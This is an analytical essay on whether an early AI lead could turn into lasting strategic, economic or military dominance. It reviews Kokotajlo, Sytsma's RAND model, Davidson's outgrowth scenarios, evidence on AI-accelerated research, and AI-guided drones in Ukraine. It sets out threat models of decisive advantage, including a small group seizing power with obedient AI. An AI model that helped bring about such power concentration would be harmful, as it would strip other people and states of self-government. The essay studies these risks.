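Horowitz suggests that AI could narrow military gaps between countries if its commercial and military uses stay closely related. Ding and Dafoe disagree and expect countries with many AI engineers and a strong civilian industry to pull ahead, as Britain pulled ahead of Russia. Both could be right about different delays, since a country might get a new model within months but need many years to put it to use across its armed forces. A holdout with a strong civilian AI industry would have much less to fear from waiting than one that had to import everything.

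### Could a lead of months be decisive?

These delays come from periods when technology changed much more slowly than it may in the future. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) asks what would happen if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, with many competing projects and no sudden jump by any of them.

Kokotajlo starts from the claim that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He gives the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of winning a war against everyone in 1910. In the contest function, those odds imply an edge of around 1.8 if m is 4, or about 10 if m is 1. If progress were 10 times as fast, 30 years of it would take three years, and at 100 times it would take about four months. A project with a lead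 of 0.3 to 3 years could therefore have a decisive strategic advantage. Under these assumptions, he put the chance that some project would gain one at 30% or more.

The lead also has to last. Kokotajlo argued that spies and leaks would not speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret and failed, but secrets are much harder to keep in a whole economy than in one company.

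He described a leader whose advantage shrinks to six months, and equated that with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years. His argument requires 30 years, so change would have to be at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later called the original argument wrong because of a more basic mistake. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart get farther apart as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars, much as published research would help every project, the first car's lead can shrink in time even as it grows in distance.

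Suppose, for example, that the world discovers 10 useful ideas a year and the leading project has 30 that nobody else has, so it is about three years ahead. Research then becomes 10 times faster, and the leader's private stock doubles to 60. Its rivals can now discover 60 ideas in a little over half a year. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need about 300 private ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. It would have to find 270 more than it started with and keep them secret.

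How long that takes depends on the leader's share of all discoveries:

| Leader's share of new ideas | Time to gain 270 private ideas at 10 times the old pace | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |

These times rest on three assumptions that favor the leader: nothing leaks, no rival finds the same idea independently, and rivals publish everything they discover. Even so, a decisive lead looks possible within a few years if progress is extremely fast or one project does a large part of the world's research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a fast period would probably have enough, and that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive if someone managed to keep it.

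The corrected argument has another weakness. The Germany of 1939 would have beaten the armies of 1910 with tanks, aircraft, factories and trained crews that had taken years to build up. A project four months ahead in ideas has little time to build anything before its rivals have the same ideas. The argument therefore works best for weapons that are mostly software, such as hacking tools, or for a world in which robots can build factories and weapons almost as fast as AI can design them.

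### Where the race stands in late 2026

The best Chinese models that anyone can download trail the leading American ones by months. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported in 2026 that estimates of the gap ranged from three to six months, while the research group Epoch AI put it closer to seven. Companies in both countries keep some models to themselves, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

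American companies now use these Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. The chairs called their use a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work. The same facts are reassuring for a country that refused to centralize, because it could download a model only months behind the best without help from the leading companies or governments.

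The gap in computing power is far larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) reports that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies well over a million for Colossus 2. Epoch projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

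China's main difficulty is making chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's lead in total computing power will fall from about 200 times to about 100 times.

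China could also buy advanced chips that it cannot make. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. By the time of The Cipher Brief's report, the US Commerce Department had cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but no chips had arrived, partly because Beijing was steering its companies toward domestic ones. How long the gap lasts therefore depends partly on the two governments.

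A copied model still needs chips to run on. If two countries have the same model but one can run ten times as many copies, that country has an advantage. A holdout can wait for models to spread, but it can't count on chips spreading the same way.

Military use is slower than either. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in war because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The conclusion is sound, but it depends on armies absorbing AI at different speeds. A seven-month lead would survive if both sides were equally slow, but one army can easily take a year or two longer than another. Aaron Estes, a former US defense and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is getting from a prototype to something troops trust. That takes clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to older systems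 not designed for AI. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, which an enemy would try to cut off in wartime.

Civilian use is uneven too. AI adoption is 28% in the United States, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index, also in The Cipher Brief. The United States ranks 24th in adoption, although it has the best models.

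In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The history of electricity supports their view for uses of AI that need new training, rules and buildings. It is less informative about attacks on computer networks, which a small team might carry out without changing the rest of the army, and it offers no precedent for a technology that could speed up its own development enough to keep followers from catching up.

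If organizations set the pace, a government might centralize to adopt faster. The Cipher Brief claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military at once, while the United States has to pass a law first. American companies can also refuse. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Disputes like this slow a dispersed system. But Russia's military also had the power to push electrification from above before 1914, and adoption was still uneven. It had excellent mines, but its army had no telephones.

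## Whether an early AI lead could become lasting economic dominance

Most industrial leads shrank as rivals copied the leader, so a holdout could often wait safely. Waiting would be far more dangerous if an AI lead fueled its own growth, because each year of delay would make it harder to catch up. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) modeled what separates the two cases. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter.

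### How the model works

The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a group of allies. Both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sytsma treats as AI that can do any job a person can do. The leader may have better technology, use AI more widely, own more chips and data centers, or have more of other capital, such as factories.

Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of zero means that the two are equal, and adding gaps has the same effect as multiplying ratios. The gap in income per person is

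Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the gap in capital, Δx is the gap in technology, and Δz is the gap in deployment, or how much AI adds to each side's workforce. The share of income that goes to capital is α, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Hardware is missing from the formula because it matters only by limiting how much AI each side can deploy.

Suppose the leader's technology is 20% better and its deployment gives it 10% more effective labor. With equal capital, its income is about 1.21 times the follower's. But a more productive economy also invests more, so the leader builds up capital until its income is 1.32 times the follower's (1.2 × 1.1). Sytsma runs one version of the model in which capital builds up at once and another in which it takes years.

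After any initial head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

λx measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. At −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. It is positive if better AI helps the leader improve AI faster than the follower can copy, which is often called an intelligence explosion. λz measures the same effect for deployment, and Sytsma always makes it negative because markets fill up and followers imitate. β measures how strongly the data and experience from wide use improve the leader's technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology speeds up deployment.

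Even if λx and λz are both negative, the gap widens when

βρ > λxλz

The left side measures how strongly wider use and better technology reinforce each other, and the right side measures how strongly those behind catch up.

In a case Sytsma calls the "scaling wall," leads fade quickly and the leader learns little from using AI. Both λx and λz are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The loop's strength, βρ, is 0.005, which is less than the 0.0625 for catching up, λxλz, so the gap closes. In the "development flywheel" case, the follower catches up almost as fast, with both λs at −0.2, but β and ρ are 0.9. The loop's strength is then 0.81, which exceeds the 0.04 for catching up, so the gap widens.

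A shortage of hardware changes the condition. The leader can then use only as much AI as its chips can run, so the gap widens only if the leader turns its higher income into more chips fast enough. With fast capital, that happens when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ is how strongly a lead in income speeds up the leader's hardware investment, and λh, which is also negative, is how fast a hardware lead fades. Sytsma's figures for three cases give:

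| Case | Plentiful hardware: loop vs. catching up | Scarce hardware: loop vs. catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 vs. 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 vs. 0.06, closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 vs. 0.0225, widens | 0.01 vs. 0.015, closes very slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 vs. 0.04, widens | 0.09 vs. 0.02, widens |

In the "stable gap" case, only the shortage of chips keeps the leader from pulling further ahead. In the flywheel case, the shortage slows the leader but also protects its lead, because the richer side can buy more of whatever is scarce.

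In this model, whether the combined feedback is positive or negative matters more than the size of the initial lead. Under the scaling wall, a leader that begins with ten times the follower's income is about 7% ahead after 20 years. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, a leader that begins 5% ahead has a hundredfold advantage in less than seven years. Even if hardware is scarce throughout, the same 5% lead grows to about a fourfold advantage in 20 years.

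However, this result follows from the form of Sytsma's equations. The feedbacks stay equally strong however large the gap becomes, so the size of the lead cannot affect whether it grows. In reality, a follower with more to copy might catch up faster. Sytsma notes that this would make fewer leads grow and turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap.

### What the simulations can tell us

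Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with either fast or slow capital. These were the results after 20 years:

| Head start | Share in which the gap closes (fast / slow capital) | Share with a 100-fold income gap (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
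| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

If two economies start equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to be 100 times as rich after 20 years. In the runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

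Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that AI progress reinforced itself. Another 80 runs reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel usually runs short of chips as deployment grows, after which the leader's spending on hardware determines the outcome.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes 62.5% of the range positive, and a positive λx always widens the gap in this model. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx must have reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other runs. Someone who accepted Sytsma's other ranges but thought λx had a 20% chance of being positive would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, not 50%.

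The top of the range for λx also rests on a guess. AI software has recently improved by about 1.4 log units a year, doubling every six months. Sytsma supposes that automated research would add three times the current rate of improvement, making it four times as fast, that half of the improvement would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress would remain after rivals copied what they could. Multiplying 1.4 by 3, 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the result would be about 0.2.

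The calculation also sets λx to 0.53, although 0.53 measures how much faster the leader's technology would improve each year and λx measures how much that difference grows as the lead widens. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the model makes the leader pull away faster than the 0.53 estimate justifies.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. These figures may be optimistic, since a country with a fifth of its rival's income might not be able to restrict the rival's supply of chips. Acting earlier worked better, and Sytsma warns that a follower that waits for certainty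 may wait too long. A government could take this as a reason to centralize early, even against a lead that would have shrunk anyway.

The follower might still have years to learn which case it is in. According to an online summary of the study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it, though some runs reached that gap in only three.

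### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma's model reduces the spread of technology to a couple of numbers. Tom Davidson looks at it more concretely in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), where he examines whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output. He calls his conclusions tentative.

Economies today grow roughly exponentially, which keeps their relative sizes fixed. If one economy is eight times as large as another and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

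Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Take two economies of 60 and 40 that do not trade, and let the larger grow by 10% a year at first. It starts 1.5 times as large as the other. After nine years it is six times as large, and less than a year later it is 50 times as large. The formula gives infinite output in the tenth year, so it can only describe a limited period before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

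Trade makes this harder for the leader, because countries that trade with each other grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could outgrow it if they trade. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

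No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from many countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to reinvent much of this itself. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half after the break, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could also cut trade gradually, or threaten to cut it to get better terms.

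Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build, even though the company published little about its methods. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model a company sells access to, and take apart any robot or phone they can buy.

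The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. AI that can do only cognitive work needs workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany, and the next generation they built might be too. Several American companies would compete to make such deals, which would leave much of the profit with the Germans.

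The leader's government could forbid these sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and it could lose customers to a rival. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. This might happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the economy. Blocking diffusion therefore requires strong central coordination, but a leader that centralized for this purpose would be doing so to get ahead, not because it had to in order to survive.

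Members of a successful bloc would also have reason to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Even if the leader succeeded, its lead might not last, because growth would slow near the limits of technology and others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Space offers far more energy than Earth does, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

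Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and thinks it plausible but unlikely. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI would have to use it to build factories and robots before rivals caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that total in nine months. But Davidson originally expected physical capital to take about a year to double after AGI, and later raised the odds somewhat. A company would be better than a country at keeping its technology to itself, but governments would have strong reasons to stop the company, since so much industry could be turned into military power.

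### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Both arguments depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern." According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and build its own successor.

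The evaluation group METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, working from inside the company between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, the models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers.

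Faster progress alone would be weak evidence that AI progress feeds on itself, because a new method can raise the pace once without making each later improvement come sooner than the last. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

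A lab's progress doesn't rise in proportion to its staff's productivity, because experiments still need computing power and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, disputes Anthropic's estimate of how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's figure implied about 40 times, while Redwood guessed about five.

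If experiments limit progress, choosing better ones matters a great deal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could match the experts' results 2.3 times as fast on the same chip, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The speed multiple had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

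The quality of the final results improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts about every 15 months without accelerating. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two of the models, as often happens in real research, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones, so the problems may not have required much invention.

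Jaffe and Sherburn then ask whether this could make AI progress self-sustaining. Tom Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that for this to happen, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research effort by roughly 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9%, but left out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. If AI directed all experiments, and if the trend on these eight problems held in leading labs, adding this skill would make progress self-sustaining under most of Cunningham's assumptions. But if a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only under the more favorable assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Progress was therefore probably not self-sustaining in late 2026, but it could become so quite quickly if labs automate the rest of their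 research.

Even self-sustaining progress would not prove that λx is positive, because λx concerns the gap between rivals. A follower that got equally good AI researchers seven months later would speed up too. Its capability gap might widen while its lag stayed at seven months, as with the second car on Kokotajlo's highway ramp. To keep increasing its lead, the leader would have to keep its best AI researchers to itself or run many more of them. Running more seems easier to sustain, since computing power spreads much more slowly than models do.

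### More code, but not much more software

A lead in AI becomes an economic lead only if people use AI to produce more of what others want. Programming is a good early test because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier.

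Developers who used all three generations of AI tools made 180% more "commits," the basic units of saved work. The gains were much smaller for finished work:

| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Consumers used even less of the extra output. Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

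The likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that each is a poor replacement for the other. Sytsma's main model instead assumes that AI replaces people perfectly. If AI and people start out contributing equally, ten times as much AI makes total output 5.5 times as large under perfect replacement. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula gives an increase of only 26%, and adding even more AI would barely raise it further.

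Sytsma's appendix considers the case where AI replaces human work imperfectly and concludes that a decisive advantage would still be possible. But it also shows that deploying AI has less effect on income while human work remains important, which weakens any feedback loop that depends on deployment. An AI leader's economy might therefore pull ahead only slowly at first, even if its AI improved very fast.

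This limit may not last, because the newest tools in the study already write and submit whole changes by themselves, and later ones could also review and release them. If AI could do every stage, the human bottleneck would disappear, perhaps suddenly. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may matter more to an economy than new phone apps, and it cannot measure quality directly.

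### Economic dominance need not bring coercive power

Davidson treats outgrowing the world as a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage, but sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. Sytsma is more cautious, and writes that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance." The model has no armies, alliances or third countries, so it cannot show whether a rich leading country could make a poorer one obey.

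Countries with very large economic advantages have failed to make others obey before. In 2021, the American economy was more than a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's, but the Taliban still took Kabul after 20 years of war. The United States could have destroyed far more of the country than it did, but it could not install a lasting government without more sacrifice than its voters would accept.

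Income per person can also exaggerate how much stronger a country is. The United States has about a quarter of China's population, so if it became 100 times as rich per person as China, its total output would be about 25 times China's. The poorer side can also put a larger share of its resources into defense. In Hirshleifer's guns-and-butter model with m set to 1, a side with five times its rival's resources has odds of only about 1.4 to 1, and a side with 100 times has odds of about 9 to 1. But in the second case the richer side spends just 9% of its resources on arms, and a leader determined to win could spend much more.

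A leader that produced 99% of the world's output for many years could probably build forces that no conventional army could resist. But it would first have to turn that output into weapons, and in the meantime its rivals could form an alliance, arm themselves or attack.

A follower can also become richer while falling behind. If its income doubled while the leader's rose two hundredfold, its people could live better than before and remain free to govern themselves. A government that cared mainly about its country's rank would see this as a serious loss, but others might accept it as long as the leader left them alone. The follower would be more vulnerable if it depended on the leader's AI, since the leader could then coerce it without military force by threatening to cut off access.

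## How large AI's military advantage is so far

Today's wars give some idea of how large AI's military advantage is now and how quickly opponents respond to it. They can't disprove predictions that AI will give one country a decisive lead, because those predictions are mostly about future systems.

### The case for a decisive military lead

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes one of the boldest cases for a large military advantage from AI. He imagines billions of superhuman AI scientists and engineers inventing weapons, making a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a country two years ahead in AI would have weapons more than 20 years ahead of its rival's. He compares this to the 20- to 30-year lead that he thinks let the US-led coalition crush Iraq in 1991. He adds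 that a lead of months might suffice if AI improved suddenly enough.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence for the military value of a technological lead than Aschenbrenner suggests, because the coalition's lopsided victory also depended on Iraq's poor training. He expects robots to build more robot factories, but a lead of months, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, leaves little time to build weapons. Hacking avoids that delay, and Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's forces by itself.

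In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang worry about a different mechanism, in which a single breakthrough catches rivals by surprise. They call such a breakthrough a superweapon. One example is a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once. They call the result "subnuclear dominance" if the rival's nuclear weapons still deter an attack, and a "strategic monopoly" if they don't.

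However, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let anyone get that far. A state that feared such a breakthrough could hack the project or bomb its data centers, and they argue that AI powers already face this threat. Rivals might therefore attack a state with a visible lead before it becomes dominant.

If Aschenbrenner is right, many kinds of weapons should eventually improve faster than opponents can adapt. The war in Ukraine shows that today's AI is far from that point. The superweapon argument depends on only one discovery that rivals can't counter, and the closest example so far comes from cryptography.

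### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target. With AI guidance, the operator picks a target while the link still works, then software on the drone follows the target's image and steers the drone for the last stretch.

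The best public figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. Its *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so Ukrainian forces can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The software recognizes targets from about a kilometer away in combat, up from 300 meters.

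CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, though the ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The baseline also varies. In 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rates of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A 70–80% hit rate is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as that. None of these figures come from a controlled test, and units may have kept AI drones for suitable targets.

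Some of AI's measured advantage comes from restoring the effectiveness that drones had lost to jamming. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, was disillusioned because jamming threw so many drones off course. The journalist David Axe argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that AI guidance has since largely solved this problem. The same software would add less against an enemy that couldn't jam drones.

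Drones can also resist jamming without AI. In 2024, Russia began flying drones that unwind a thin fiber-optic cable behind them and receive commands through it, so jammers can't block the signal. Ukraine soon built its own versions. The cable is heavy, can snag, and limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs a skilled operator. But an army without AI guidance could use these drones to recover part of its rival's advantage. Russia and Ukraine now hang nets over supply roads and shoot at incoming drones from close range, which can stop a drone regardless of how it is controlled.

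Decoys and camouflage have had mixed success against AI recognition. CSIS finds that the software can identify some targets whose disguises fool the human eye, but developers have to keep retraining it on new battlefield images as the other side improves its disguises. An army that stopped collecting data would probably lose some of its advantage.

Longer-range AI drones may matter more. Since spring 2026, Ukrainian fixed-wing drones with AI targeting have hit Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe thinks the drones may prove decisive, partly because Ukraine builds tens of thousands of them a year.

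Russia has similar weapons. By mid-2024, it claimed that its Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, hit 77.7% of the time, about the same rate as Ukraine's AI drones. Outsiders can't easily check how many failures that figure leaves out. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) puts the Lancet's price at $30,000 to $35,000 and reports that Russia used smuggled Nvidia chips for its automatic targeting. By October 2026, both countries were using AI-powered drones, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

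Neither side needed leading AI models for any of this. Gupta and Reddie note in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that Ukraine's drones run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. China's shortage of advanced chips would therefore do little to keep it from building similar drones. CSIS finds that engineers can reproduce a captured drone's hardware in weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy.

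### Separating AI from cheap mass production

In mid-2026, the defense journalist Patrick Tucker argued in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* that the story of the war had shifted in Ukraine's favor. But robots don't necessarily use AI. When Ukraine carried out its first attack without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, it used dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones, and people steered all of them by remote control.

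AI was also rare during much of the period when drones came to dominate the battlefield. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI, or about 0.5%. Even if each of those was five times as likely to hit as a drone without AI, they would have raised total hits by only 2%. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described AI on both sides' drones as limited to narrow tasks. By then, Russian drones were already making some Ukrainian supply roads nearly unusable. One Ukrainian soldier reported that they hit two or three vehicles a day on a single highway near Pokrovsk, so troops had to carry supplies in on foot, according to the institute's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects Battlefield Air Interdiction*.

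The number of drones can also grow faster than their accuracy. Ruzic reports that Britain's drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. That tenfold rise is greater than any of the estimates of what AI guidance adds to each drone. Similarly, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change in warfare to large numbers of expendable machines that work well enough and cost far less than today's military equipment.

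Estimates of AI's effect can be far too high when they include the effect of buying more drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, and said this would easily increase their killing power twelvefold. But if half of the drones became 3.5 times as effective and the rest stayed the same, the average drone would be only 2.25 times as effective. Even a fivefold gain in half of them would only triple the average. The rest of a twelvefold increase would have to come from buying more drones.

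But AI makes mass production more useful because it reduces the need for skilled operators. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to fly drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. An army with plenty of drones but few trained pilots would gain more from AI than the hit rates suggest.

Defenders have adapted to mass attacks too. Ukraine shot down 80.2% of incoming weapons in December 2025 and 90% in March 2026, even as Russia broke its record for air attacks (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). The share getting through fell by about half, so Russia would have had to launch about twice as many weapons to do the same damage. Russia has also turned to faster, jet-powered drones. Ukraine was stopping only 55% of these by September, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and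 similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

Other weapons have improved for reasons that may have little to do with AI. Russia's guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, which Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes to satellite-related upgrades.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

AI's contribution to choosing targets and planning attacks is harder to measure. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said in March that AI tools helped his forces sift through huge amounts of data in seconds, and that people still made the final decisions about what to strike.

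In 1991, the coalition attacked about 150 targets on its first day of bombing Iraq, not counting troops and air-defense missile sites. Most of the increase since then probably comes from guided bombs. They made up less than a tenth of the bombs the coalition dropped in 1991, but they are now standard, so one aircraft can hit several targets in a flight. Planners still have to find and check the larger number of targets, and AI may well have helped them do it in time. Nobody has published a comparison with planners who worked without AI.

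Iran still did serious damage, even though it was much weaker than the United States, which had an enormous advantage in the air. Its missiles and drones hit American bases and cities in several Gulf states, and one drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on the second day of the war. Iran also stopped most commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Faster targeting could not quickly remove these threats, because Iran could scatter small launchers across a large country and needed only a few successful attacks to frighten shipowners away.

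### Hiding and finding

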